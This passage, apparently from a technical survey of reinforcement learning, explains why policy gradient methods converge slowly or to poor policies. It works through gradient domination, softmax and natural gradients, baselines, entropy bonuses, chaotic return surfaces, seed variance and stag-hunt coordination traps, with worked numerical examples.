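The start of an episode accounts for a share 1 − γ of discounted time, so d_π(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s) for every policy π, where μ is the distribution of starting states. If μ gives some weight to every state the best policy π* visits, the ratio d_π*(s)/d_π(s) is finite at those states. For tabular policies, every stationary point is then provably a global maximum, which is the strongest version of the claim about local optima.

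The two-move example has no discounting, so we can replace the shares of time with expected visits per episode. If every episode starts from the beginning, the best policy visits the state after B once per episode, while the policy AA with q = 0 never visits it. The ratio is infinite and the slope is zero, so the inequality puts no limit on the gap. If a tenth of episodes start after a B, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10. The largest first-order gain is 0.2, because always answering B with B would gain 2 in a tenth of episodes. The inequality then limits the gap to 10 × 0.2 = 2, and the actual gap is 1.

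Domination also gives a limit on training time. Agarwal and colleagues studied projected gradient ascent, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, it finds a policy within ε of the best return after about

64γSA·D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

steps, where D is the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s). For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, D = 10 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest conceivable return), this is about 10¹¹ steps. The figure is an upper limit, and real runs may be far quicker, but it shows how little a landscape without bad optima promises about speed.

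### Gradients that vanish far from the goal

Agarwal and colleagues also gave an example in which training always starts from the same state. The agent starts at one end of a chain of H + 2 states and earns a reward only at the other end. Only one of its four actions leads towards the goal. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), so rewards at the far end still count.

Their Proposition 4.1 covers every policy that gives all actions a nonzero probability but gives the useful action a probability below 1/4 in each state. For these policies, the gradient and the higher derivatives up to an order of roughly H/(40 log 2H) − 1 are at most (1/3)^(H/4), yet the return is at least about (H + 1)/8 below the best possible. With H = 1,000, the gradient and all the second derivatives are below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the shortfall is at least 125.

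This is an extreme plateau. The probability of reaching the goal is tiny because the agent must repeatedly choose the useful action, much as the product of ten small weights was nearly flat in the deep linear network. Methods that use curvature to escape saddle points do not help, because the curvature is as small as the gradient. The exact gradient is already too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to use reliably, and sampling would make the problem worse because the agent would almost never observe a reward.

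The result is consistent with gradient domination because the ratio of visits grows at least as fast as 4^H. Agarwal and colleagues point out that methods that deliberately explore unfamiliar states solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

### Softmax policies: convergence at a price

In practice, policies rarely use raw probabilities as parameters. A *softmax* policy has an unrestricted score θ(s, a) for each state and action, and makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). The chain rule changes the gradient, which for these scores is

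∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d_π(s) π(a | s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here A(s, a), the *advantage*, is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state. Because of the new factor π(a | s), an excellent action with a tiny probability adds almost nothing to the gradient. Any nearly deterministic policy therefore has a gradient close to zero, however poor the policy is, so gradient domination no longer guarantees that a policy with a small gradient is close to optimal.

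Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless proved that exact gradient ascent on softmax scores converges to the best return, provided that every state has a positive probability of being a starting state and the steps are small enough. They did not give a rate of convergence. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that, under the same conditions, the shortfall from the best return after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. It also showed that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t on any problem.

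The constant can be large because it is proportional to 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action in any state during training. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with a *bandit*, a problem with a single state and one choice per episode. The three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second action.

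The delay arises because the gradient for each action's score is the action's probability times its advantage. At the second start, the best action has a slightly larger advantage than the runner-up but only a fifth of the runner-up's probability, so the runner-up's score rises over four times as fast. Once the policy mostly plays the runner-up, its average return is near 0.9, which leaves the best action with an advantage of only about 0.1 and a very small probability. The stall loses little reward here, since 0.9 is nearly the best return, but a larger gap between the two rewards would not by itself remove the dependence on c. In a bandit with K actions, starting with equal probabilities for all actions keeps c at 1/K or higher, which limits the shortfall to 5K²/t.

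In the two-move example, softmax scores make the trap at AA temporary, even when every episode starts from the beginning. Suppose again that the agent always follows A with A, and that it starts at p = q = 0.1. Ascent on the raw probabilities ends at AA. With softmax, p never quite reaches zero, so q keeps rising slowly. By the time q reaches 1/2, p has fallen to about 0.35%, and it then recovers. From p = q = 0.01, however, p falls to about 10⁻²³ before it recovers. The run still converges to BB in theory, but the agent would play AA for the length of any practical run.

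Agarwal and colleagues left open whether softmax gradient ascent always escapes suboptimal policies when training doesn't start in every state. Mei and colleagues showed that it can fail when the problem consists of several bandits with no route between them, because the policy never improves in a bandit where training never starts. They left open the case where the states are connected.

### Delays that compound

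Full coverage and an even starting policy are enough for a fast run in a bandit, but not when rewards depend on a long sequence of decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem with at most three actions per state in which softmax ascent needs at least

(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, when the best return from the main states is close to 1. S is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of moves over which rewards matter. The agent has exact gradients, begins with an even policy and starts training episodes evenly across all states.

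The main states form a chain. In each one, the best action leads to an earlier state and is worthwhile only if the agent already acts well there. The other actions give about half as much reward, but most of it comes immediately. Until the agent has learned to act well two states earlier, the best action looks like the worst, so its probability keeps shrinking. The longer this lasts, the longer the probability takes to recover. Li and colleagues show that the time each state needs is at least about the time needed by the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Leaving constants aside, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps.

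This problem has no bad local optima, and Mei and colleagues' 1/t guarantee applies to it, but the constant c is so small that the guarantee is useless. The whole shortfall is in the first bracket from the first section, the distance between where the run is and where it would eventually end. Li and colleagues designed the problem as an extreme case of slow convergence. Their theorem requires the number of states to exceed a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶, which is already 240 million times that constant at γ = 0.96, so it does not show how often ordinary tasks cause such delays.

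The *natural policy gradient* avoids them by rescaling the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behaviour. For tabular softmax policies, each step multiplies the probability of an action by exp(ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ)), then rescales the state's probabilities to sum to 1. The change in an action's score is not scaled by the number of visits to the state or by the action's current probability. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, whatever the number of states and wherever episodes start. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 that is 200 steps, compared with the earlier limit of 10¹¹ for projected gradient ascent.

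In the two-move example, this rule raises q at full speed even if the agent almost never opens with B, because an exact calculation includes the advantage of every action in every state. An agent that learns from experience has to visit a state to estimate the advantages of the actions there. According to Li and colleagues, the natural gradient underlies widely used algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but those algorithms work from samples and the 200-step guarantee does not apply to them.

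### A connected set of good policies

The path out of AA is an instance of a general result. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proved that, for tabular policies, the set of policies with at least a given return is connected. A continuous path connects any two tabular policies, and the return along it never drops below the lower of their two returns.

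Averaging the action probabilities does not produce such a path. Suppose we move evenly from AA, with q = 0, to BB, with q = 1, so that p and q both equal m, the fraction of the way travelled. The return is 1 − m + 2m², which falls to 0.875 at m = 1/4 because the agent sometimes opens with B and then plays A.

Zeng and colleagues weight each policy's probabilities by how often that policy visits the state. If μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) are the long-run shares of time that policies π₁ and π₂ spend in state s, the policy at position α on the path is

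π_α(a | s) = [αμ₁(s)π₁(a | s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)π₂(a | s)] / [αμ₁(s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)].

This policy takes each action in each state as often as a mixture that follows π₁ for a fraction α of the time and π₂ for the rest. The average reward depends only on those frequencies, so it changes linearly between the two end points. In the two-move example, only BB visits the state after B, so the mixture has the same action probabilities as BB there, and q is 1. The return is then 1 + m, with no dip.

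The example also shows why the theorem needs a condition. At m = 0 the policy is AA with q = 0, but for any positive m the formula gives q = 1, so the path begins with a jump. Zeng and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that the agent keeps visiting every state under every policy. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the visits do not follow a fixed cycle. The two-move problem violates the visiting condition, but we can remove the jump by first raising q from 0 to 1 while p is zero.

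Zeng and colleagues extend the result to neural network policies under further conditions. Each state must have a distinct input, and the activation function must be strictly increasing with an unlimited range, which allows leaky ReLUs but not ordinary ones. The first layer needs at least twice as many units as there are states, and each later layer must be narrower than the one before. A task with a million states would therefore need at least two million units in the first layer. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for large problems, and the networks that play video games or control robots are far narrower than the result requires.

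Connectedness resembles the low-loss curves that Garipov and colleagues found between image classifiers, but it is proved for all good policies, not only those that training reaches. It rules out strict bad local maxima, since a point higher than everything around it would be cut off from better policies. It does not rule out flat ones like AA, and it does not mean that the gradient points along the path. Zeng and colleagues stress that neither connectedness nor gradient domination implies the other, and give a counterexample for each direction. A volcano-shaped surface is connected in this sense, but the stationary point at the bottom of its crater violates gradient domination. Gradient domination holds without connectedness on a surface with two separate peaks of equal height and no other stationary points.

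Their path also connects any two policies that have the best return through a continuous range of others with the same return, so a designer could choose the one that uses the least energy or is easiest to build.

### Hidden state and restricted policies

The guarantees so far assume that the policy can choose its action probabilities separately in each state. The agent that cannot tell its moves apart must use the same number for p, a and q, so it cannot raise q alone, as the path out of AA requires. The policies with a return of at least 1 then form two disconnected pieces, p = 0 and the interval from p = 2/3 to p = 1.

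Better starting states do little for this agent. If a tenth of episodes start after a B, the boundary between the two basins moves only from p = 0.333 to p = 0.296. Telling the agent which move it is making does not help either. With separate probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the two moves, the return is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + 2p₁p₂, and a small increase in either or both lowers the return from AA. What the agent lacks is a memory of its first move. (Two agents who each make one move without seeing the other's would face the same landscape, and a later section covers such games.)

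The same problem can arise in a fully visible environment if the policy class is too simple. Bhandari and Russo give an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and each crossing costs 2. If the discount factor is above 1/2, the best policy is to go right and stay there. Suppose the policy must choose "right" with the same probability in both states. This class still contains the best policy, which chooses "right" with probability 1. But when the starting probability is low, a small increase mostly adds crossings back and forth, so gradient descent on the cost leads to staying on the left forever.

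The condition that fails is *closure under policy improvement*. A policy improvement step chooses the best action in each state, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards. Bhandari and Russo proved that there are no bad stationary points if the policy class always contains the result of such a step (closure), the one-step choice has no bad stationary points, and the starting states cover the states the best policy visits. At AA in the two-move example, the improvement step keeps A as the first move but plays B second if the first move was B. The agent with a single probability cannot represent that combination, so its policy class is not closed.

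A policy class can be closed under policy improvement without having a separate parameter for every state. In linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering problem, the state changes linearly with the action and the cost is quadratic. Improving a linear policy gives another linear policy, so gradient descent over linear policies has no suboptimal stationary points. Bhandari and Russo find the same for threshold policies in stopping problems, such as deciding when to accept an offer. They also bound how much worse than optimal a stationary point can be when the policy class is only approximately closed.

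Zeng and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Fatkhullin and Polyak that, in linear-quadratic control, the sets of good policies are connected when the controller observes the full state, but not when it observes only part of it. They leave open whether the same is true of problems with finitely many states. The two-move agent is a small example in which the set of good policies without memory is disconnected.

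### Ranking actions with limited features

Large problems have too many states to store each one's action probabilities in a table, so the policy computes them from features, which is called *function approximation*. Earlier theory for the natural policy gradient bounded how far the trained policy falls short of the best one by an optimisation error, which shrinks with training, plus an approximation error, which measures how badly the features fit the true values. This theory therefore guarantees reaching the best policy only when the features fit perfectly.

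*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that softmax policy gradient with linear functions of fixed features converges to the best policy whenever some adequate linear function ranks the actions in the same order as their true rewards, even if it doesn't fit those rewards perfectly. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) likewise finds that, for bandits, a key requirement is that some linear function of the features preserves the order of the rewards.

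A bandit with one feature shows why the order of the rewards matters. Let the probability of an action with feature x be proportional to exp(θx). The derivative of the expected reward with respect to θ is then the covariance between feature and reward under the current policy. Suppose three actions have features −1, 0 and 1 and rewards 0, 1 and 10. The reward increases with the feature, so the covariance is positive at every θ and gradient ascent converges to the best action from any start, even though no straight line fits the rewards.

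If the same three actions instead pay 1, 0 and 2, neither a rising nor a falling line ranks them correctly. When the action that pays 1 starts with a probability above two-thirds, the covariance is negative, and exact gradient ascent moves towards that action and away from the one that pays 2. The problem therefore has a bad local optimum at infinity, even with one state, one parameter and no noise.

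The natural policy gradient has a weaker requirement. According to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, it succeeds exactly when the best linear fit to the rewards still ranks the best action first. For rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the best fit through the origin is x/2, which ranks the best action first, so by this criterion the natural gradient would escape a trap where ordinary gradient ascent gets stuck. Both ordering results assume fixed features, but a deep network changes its features as it trains, so they do not establish convergence for the policies that most practitioners use.

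## How a policy settles on a poor action before trying better ones

Most agents, unlike those in the previous section, have to estimate the gradient from their own experience. They can therefore also end up with a poor policy because they stop trying the actions that would have led them to a better one.

In supervised learning, each pass through the data gives the network an error for every training example. A reinforcement learning agent receives rewards only for the actions it takes, so each update to its policy also changes the data for the next update. If an update makes a good action rarer, the agent has fewer chances to learn that it is good. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, describe this as a vicious cycle in which bad updates lead to worse policies, which lead to worse updates.

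### One good action in a hundred

Consider a bandit whose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and a softmax policy that favours the second-best action, choosing them with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The expected reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.892. The gradient for each action's score is the action's probability times (its reward − 0.892).

| Action | Reward | Probability | Gradient of its score |
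|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00108 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.00784 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.01 | −0.00892 |

The second action's score rises about seven times as fast as the best action's, although its reward is only 0.008 above average and the best action's is 0.108 above. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the best action's probability falls to about 0.6% over the first 500 steps. By then the worst action has become so rare that the average reward is close to 0.9, and it soon exceeds the second action's reward. The best action's probability then recovers, reaching one half after about 2,000 steps.

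Now suppose the agent plays one action at a time and learns only from the reward it gets. After action a earns reward r, the simplest policy gradient update with step size 1 adds r(1 − π(a)) to that action's score and subtracts rπ(a′) from the score of every other action a′. Playing the best action raises its score by 0.99, while playing the second action lowers the best action's score by 0.009. On average, the best action's score rises by 0.01 × 0.99 − 0.98 × 0.009 = 0.00108 per try, as before.

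But that average depends on the agent playing the best action, which happens once in a hundred tries. Even if the best action's probability stayed at 1%, an agent would have a 37% chance of not playing it in the first 100 tries. Until the agent does, that probability falls nearly every time it plays something else, because any positive reward makes the action just played more likely.

### Subtracting a baseline

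A *baseline* is a number b that the agent subtracts from the reward r before each update. If b does not depend on the action just taken, the average update stays the same. This is because raising the probability of one action lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount, so the effect of b cancels out over all actions. Individual updates do change. With b = 0.892, playing the second action lowers the best action's score by 0.00008 instead of 0.009.

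Researchers usually use a baseline to make gradient estimates less noisy, but Chung and colleagues showed that it has other effects too. They calculated the baseline that gives the lowest variance, then raised or lowered it by the same amount. Both changes produce the same variance, so they would lead to the same behaviour if variance were all that mattered.

They compared these baselines on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using the natural policy gradient and a starting policy that chose the best action only 0.6% of the time. Some of the 15 runs with the lowered baseline settled on the second-best action, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline, but none did with the raised one. Most rewards exceed a low baseline, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call *committal* behaviour. A high baseline pushes the agent towards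 other actions because most rewards fall below it.

The same pattern appeared in a gridworld of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal furthest away. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines kept the policy's entropy higher for longer and tended to give better returns, although these policies did not fully converge to the best policy.

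### How fast a policy can safely commit

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) defined a measure of how quickly a method commits to an action. Suppose an agent happens to draw the same action a at every step. Its probability of choosing any other action then shrinks, and the *committal rate* is the largest exponent κ for which this probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ after t steps. They proved that a method is certain to reach the best policy only if κ is at most 1 for every inferior action.

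The probability that an agent never tries another action is the product of its probabilities of repeating the same action at each step. If the probability of trying something else is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product after t steps is 1/(t + 1), which tends to zero. If the probability of trying something else halves each time, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the product never falls below 0.288, so the agent has a 29% chance of repeating the same action forever.

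The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1, while the natural gradient's is infinite when there is no baseline. In the three-action example, the natural gradient adds the step size times r/π(a) to the score of the action played. If the agent plays the second action ten times in a row with a step size of 1, the best action's probability falls from 1% to about one in a million. The chance that the agent plays the second action at every step, and so never tries the other two, is 97%. With the ordinary softmax gradient, the chance that it has tried neither is about 8% after 1,000 steps and 1.6% after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

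This reverses the ranking from the previous section, where the natural gradient was much faster because every update used the exact advantage of every action. Mei and colleagues proved that the trade-off holds for any method that responds in the same way to the best action and at least one inferior action, under a mild further condition. Such a method can either be certain of reaching the best policy or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both.

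Later work strengthened the guarantee for the slower method, the sampled softmax gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that it converges at a rate of 1/t with a constant step size, even when the rewards are noisy. The method's updates never let an action's probability fall faster than about 1/t, so the agent keeps trying every action. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the convergence result to any constant step size, but only in the limit of infinite time. Both results still allow convergence to take an extremely long time.

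### Ways to avoid committing too early

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient converges to the best policy, at a rate of 1/t, when the policy's current expected reward is subtracted as a baseline. The baseline works by making updates less aggressive, not by lowering their variance, which is unbounded with or without it. In the three-action example, it reduces the first increase in the second action's score from 0.918 to 0.008. However, the proof uses the true expected reward, and for noisy rewards its step size also depends on the true average reward of the chosen action. A real agent would have to estimate both.

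Another remedy is to collect data with a different policy from the one being trained. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient converges with any bounded baseline if the data-collecting policy keeps trying every action and the updates correct for the difference between the two policies. The data-collecting policy's smallest action probability may shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t.

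One can also train several agents and keep the best. If each run has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that five independent runs all fail is about 0.2%. Mei and colleagues use this to explain why practitioners often need several random seeds, since popular methods such as PPO build on the natural gradient. They call this need unavoidable, but that claim goes further than their theorem, which covers idealised updates with noiseless rewards. PPO usually includes a learned baseline and limits how much each update changes the policy.

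None of these failures requires a bad local optimum. In the three-action bandit, as long as all the scores are finite, some small change to them raises the expected reward. The agent fails because it can no longer tell from its samples which change would do so. A poor final return is therefore weak evidence that the landscape has bad local optima.

### A gridworld with exact gradients

*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) isolates the effect of the optimization landscape by calculating the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a better reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. Its softmax policy has a separate score for each action in each square. About 25% of random initial policies still led to the poorer reward.

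They examined the poorer solution by moving the parameters θ a small distance α in a random direction d, then the same distance in the opposite direction. If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the two changes in return and H is the Hessian, then

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ ≈ 2α∇J(θ) · d and Δ⁺ + Δ⁻ ≈ α²dᵀHd.

The difference measures the slope in that direction and the sum measures the curvature. At the poorer solution, the slope was negligible, the curvature was slightly negative, and no sampled direction improved the return. Ahmed and colleagues describe the region around this solution as very flat and call the policy locally optimal. A long plateau would give much the same measurements, because a nearly deterministic softmax policy has a tiny gradient whether or not it is locally optimal.

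They also found a valley of low return on the straight line from the poorer solution to the better one. As with image classifiers, this valley does not show that the two solutions are disconnected.

### What an entropy bonus changes

Ahmed and colleagues then added an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The objective becomes

J_τ(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ + τH(π(· | sₜ)))], with H(π(· | s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

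Here H is the policy entropy and τ sets the size of the bonus. When training began with a positive τ that was gradually reduced, no run ended at the poorer reward. The bonus helped by changing the landscape. With it, many directions led uphill from the old poor solution, and a smooth path connected the two solutions. A common explanation is that the bonus encourages exploration, but this agent had exact gradients and did not need to explore.

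In the three-action example, the bonus effectively adds −τ log π(a) to an action's reward, which raises the reward of rare actions most. With τ = 0.1, the gradient for the best action's score rises from 0.00108 to 0.0056 and the gradient for the second action's score falls from 0.0078 to −0.0011, so the policy moves towards the best action from the first step.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for the same effect in simulated robots, using policies that add random noise to each action. With the noise turned off for testing, policies trained with more noise in the one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker reached final rewards two to eight times as high as those trained with the least noise. When the policy was noisy, reward sometimes rose steadily along a straight line from a poor solution to a good one, though an optimiser would still have to find that direction. In a third robot, HalfCheetah,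 more noise barely changed the landscape or the final reward. Each average came from only five seeds, but the contrast suggests that the benefit depends on the task.

But the bonus also changes the objective. In a bandit, the policy that maximises J_τ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). For the three-action example with τ = 0.1, that policy plays the best action 73% of the time and has an average reward of 0.97. With τ = 1, its average reward is only 0.80, which is less than the 0.9 from always playing the second action. A small τ keeps the optimum close to the true one but does less to move the policy away from a poor action, so practitioners often start with a larger bonus and reduce it.

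*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) showed that an entropy bonus can do more damage when decisions follow one another. In its example, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1 to choose between two states, then picks another number in the same range. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. Without the bonus, the good state is clearly better for an agent that can act precisely. With a bonus of weight 1, the value of a state is the logarithm of the integral of exp(Q(a)) over its actions, where Q(a) is the discounted reward for action a. The bad state then has the higher value, about −0.3 compared with −0.6 for the good state, because the agent can act at random there without further loss.

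Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that includes an entropy bonus, learned to choose the bad state, while PPO chose the good one. By the same calculation, the good state is better if the bonus has a weight below about 0.86, so the failure depends on the size of the bonus relative to the rewards. Zhang and colleagues also trained both algorithms to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path. SAC learned with simplified physics but always failed with more realistic physics, where PPO could succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that tasks like this need precise actions at critical moments, which a bonus for randomness discourages.

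### Return surfaces without a gradient

Some control problems may not have a gradient to estimate. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies chaotic systems, in which a tiny difference between two trajectories grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the system's *Lyapunov exponent*. If λ is greater than −log γ, where γ is the discount factor, the difference grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and a tiny change to the policy can change the return disproportionately.

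For deterministic policies with no time limit, they proved that a parameter change of size δ changes the return by at most a constant times δ^p, where p = (−log γ)/λ, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the exponential rate at which nearby trajectories diverge. A smooth function needs an exponent of at least 1. If the difference between trajectories doubles every ten steps and γ = 0.99, then p is about 0.145. Under this bound, a parameter change a million times smaller might make the change in return only about seven times smaller. With γ = 0.9, p is about 1.5 for the same system, and the return is smooth.

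The theorem limits how rough the surface can be, but it does not prove that every chaotic problem reaches that limit. If the reward is constant, for example, the surface is flat whatever the dynamics. Wang and colleagues therefore constructed examples that reach the limit and measured roughness in standard tasks. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated an exponent of about 0.43 at one random parameter setting. The surface for an ordinary inverted pendulum appeared smooth. Hopper's surface looked nearly straight at γ = 0.8 but extremely jagged at γ = 0.99.

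Wang and colleagues approximated the infinite sum by its first 1,000 terms. They point out that the return does have a gradient when the time limit is finite and the dynamics are smooth, though it may vary too rapidly to be of much use. They also measured returns with the policy's noise turned off. Random actions can average out some of the roughness, which may be why Ahmed and colleagues found smoother surfaces for noisier Hopper policies.

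### How much results vary with the seed

These mechanisms suggest that identically configured agents could end with very different returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in 2018, Henderson and colleagues changed only the random seed in several policy gradient methods and got learning curves that did not overlap, which made comparisons between algorithms unreliable.

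The problem persists in recent work. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In their supervised experiments, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance never exceeded 5% of the task's full score range, but many reinforcement learning results varied far more. Only about 32% of the reinforcement learning results were consistent with a bell curve, and some had two separate peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and the usual summary of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation did not cover the failed runs.

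We would expect two peaks if some runs get trapped, but the peaks do not show whether the trap is a local optimum, a plateau or a lack of useful samples. Tanaka and Mahmood also averaged the return over the whole of training, so a run that learned late would score poorly even if its final policy were good. Returns varied less with SAC than with PPO, and normalising activations inside the network reduced the variation for PPO but made little difference for SAC.

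Agents that learn the values of actions, rather than using policy gradients, can also differ widely between seeds. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports success rates from 0.26 to 0.67 for such agents on one 8 × 8 task. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports small differences in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, with a standard deviation in success rate that was typically about 3 to 8 percentage points. This fits the idea that chance differences grow when agents generate their own training data, but the two studies used different tasks and algorithms, so comparing them is not a direct test.

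Seed variation can also hide the effect of a change in the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives with three seeds each. One behavioural measure ranged from −0.070 to 0.110 across seeds under the same objective, a larger variation than the difference between the two objectives.

There is less evidence on whether larger networks reduce the problem. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to write code, using three seeds for each setting. The standard deviation of the share of problems solved was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for the smaller model and at most about 0.5 for the larger one. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be half the estimate or six times as large. In one setting, the larger model's rate of failures caused by hitting resource limits varied more than its share of problems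 solved, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

That comparison does not show what happens when a larger policy network learns a task from scratch. Extra units helped the student networks in supervised learning because they added directions in which the loss could decrease, and every training example still contributed to the gradient. In the three-action bandit, three scores can already represent every policy, and adding parameters would not by itself make the agent try the best action more often.

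## Local optima that are different strategies

An agent that samples too little can miss a better policy even if the landscape has no bad local optimum. When several agents learn together, bad local optima appear even in very simple problems, because each agent's best action depends on what the others do. An agent may gain nothing by changing its policy unless the others change theirs too, and ordinary policy gradient methods update each agent's policy as if the others were fixed.

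### Apples or the monster

Monster-Hunt is a game for two agents on a 5 × 5 grid that contains a monster and two apples. If both agents meet the monster at the same time, each earns 5. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2, and an agent that eats an apple earns 2. If each agent makes just one choice, the payoffs are as follows.

| Own choice | Partner hunts | Partner picks apples |
|---|---|---|
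| Hunt | 5 | −2 |
| Pick apples | 2 | 2 |

This is a *stag hunt*, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can keep tracking a stag together or break off to catch a hare alone. Joint hunting and joint apple-picking are both Nash equilibria, because an agent that leaves either one on its own loses reward. Joint hunting gives each agent a reward of 5, compared with only 2 for joint apple-picking.

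If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting gives an average reward of 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2, which exceeds the reward of 2 for picking apples only if q is above 4/7. Two learners that both start at one half would average 1.5 from hunting and 2 from picking apples. Each therefore hunts less often, which lowers the other's average reward for hunting, and both end up picking apples. If the two starting probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, exact gradient ascent in small steps leads to joint hunting only when they add up to more than 8/7, which happens for 37% of starts.

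A single controller that chose for both agents would avoid this trap, because it could raise the return by shifting probability directly from "both pick apples" to "both hunt". When two separate policies shift toward hunting, sometimes only one agent hunts, and that agent loses 2. Hidden state created the same kind of trap for the agent with two moves. Giving each agent the sum of both rewards shrinks the trap but doesn't remove it. Hunting is then worthwhile once q exceeds 2/7, and 84% of starts lead to both agents hunting.

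The table simplifies the real game. Each episode lasts 50 steps, the monster moves towards the nearest agent, and the agents can see each other and react. The prediction also depends on the exact rewards. An appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper gives the value of an apple as 1, while the main text gives 2. With a value of 1, the threshold would fall to 3/7, and learners that start at one half would end up hunting.

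### Changing the rewards to find another strategy

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, analysed stag hunts in general. Let a be the payoff when both agents hunt, b the payoff for defecting while the partner hunts, c the payoff for hunting alone and d the payoff when neither hunts, with a > b ≥ d > c. Suppose that a − b = ε(d − c) for some ε between 0 and 1. A small ε means that hunting with a willing partner gains little compared with what a lone hunter loses. An agent then has a reason to hunt more only if its partner hunts with probability above 1/(1 + ε), and the chance that policy gradient reaches joint hunting from a random start is at most

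1 − 1/(1 + ε)².

For Monster-Hunt, ε is 3/4 and the limit is 67%, compared with the 37% calculated above. The limit is loose because the proof counts every start at which at least one agent's probability of hunting initially rises. Tracking both agents to the end of training gives the exact probability, 2ε²/(1 + ε)², which shrinks much faster than the limit as the risk grows. With a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = −100, the theorem's limit is about 2%, but the exact figure is about 0.02%. Tang and colleagues also trained PPO on a ten-round version of this game with penalties from 5 to 100. It rarely reached joint hunting, and did so less often as the penalty increased.

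Their remedy is *reward randomisation*, which trains agents on altered versions of the rewards and then tests the resulting policies in the original game. If we remove the penalty for meeting the monster alone, the expected reward for hunting is 5q, which exceeds 2 when q is above 0.4, so learners that start at q = 0.5 end up hunting. When we restore the penalty, neither agent gains by switching, because hunting with a partner that always hunts still gives a reward of 5.

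Random sampling can find a helpful change to the payoffs. Tang and colleagues proved that if all four payoffs are random numbers between −1 and 1, each draw has at least a 40% chance of leading to joint hunting. With ten draws, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least 99.4%, however large the original penalty was.

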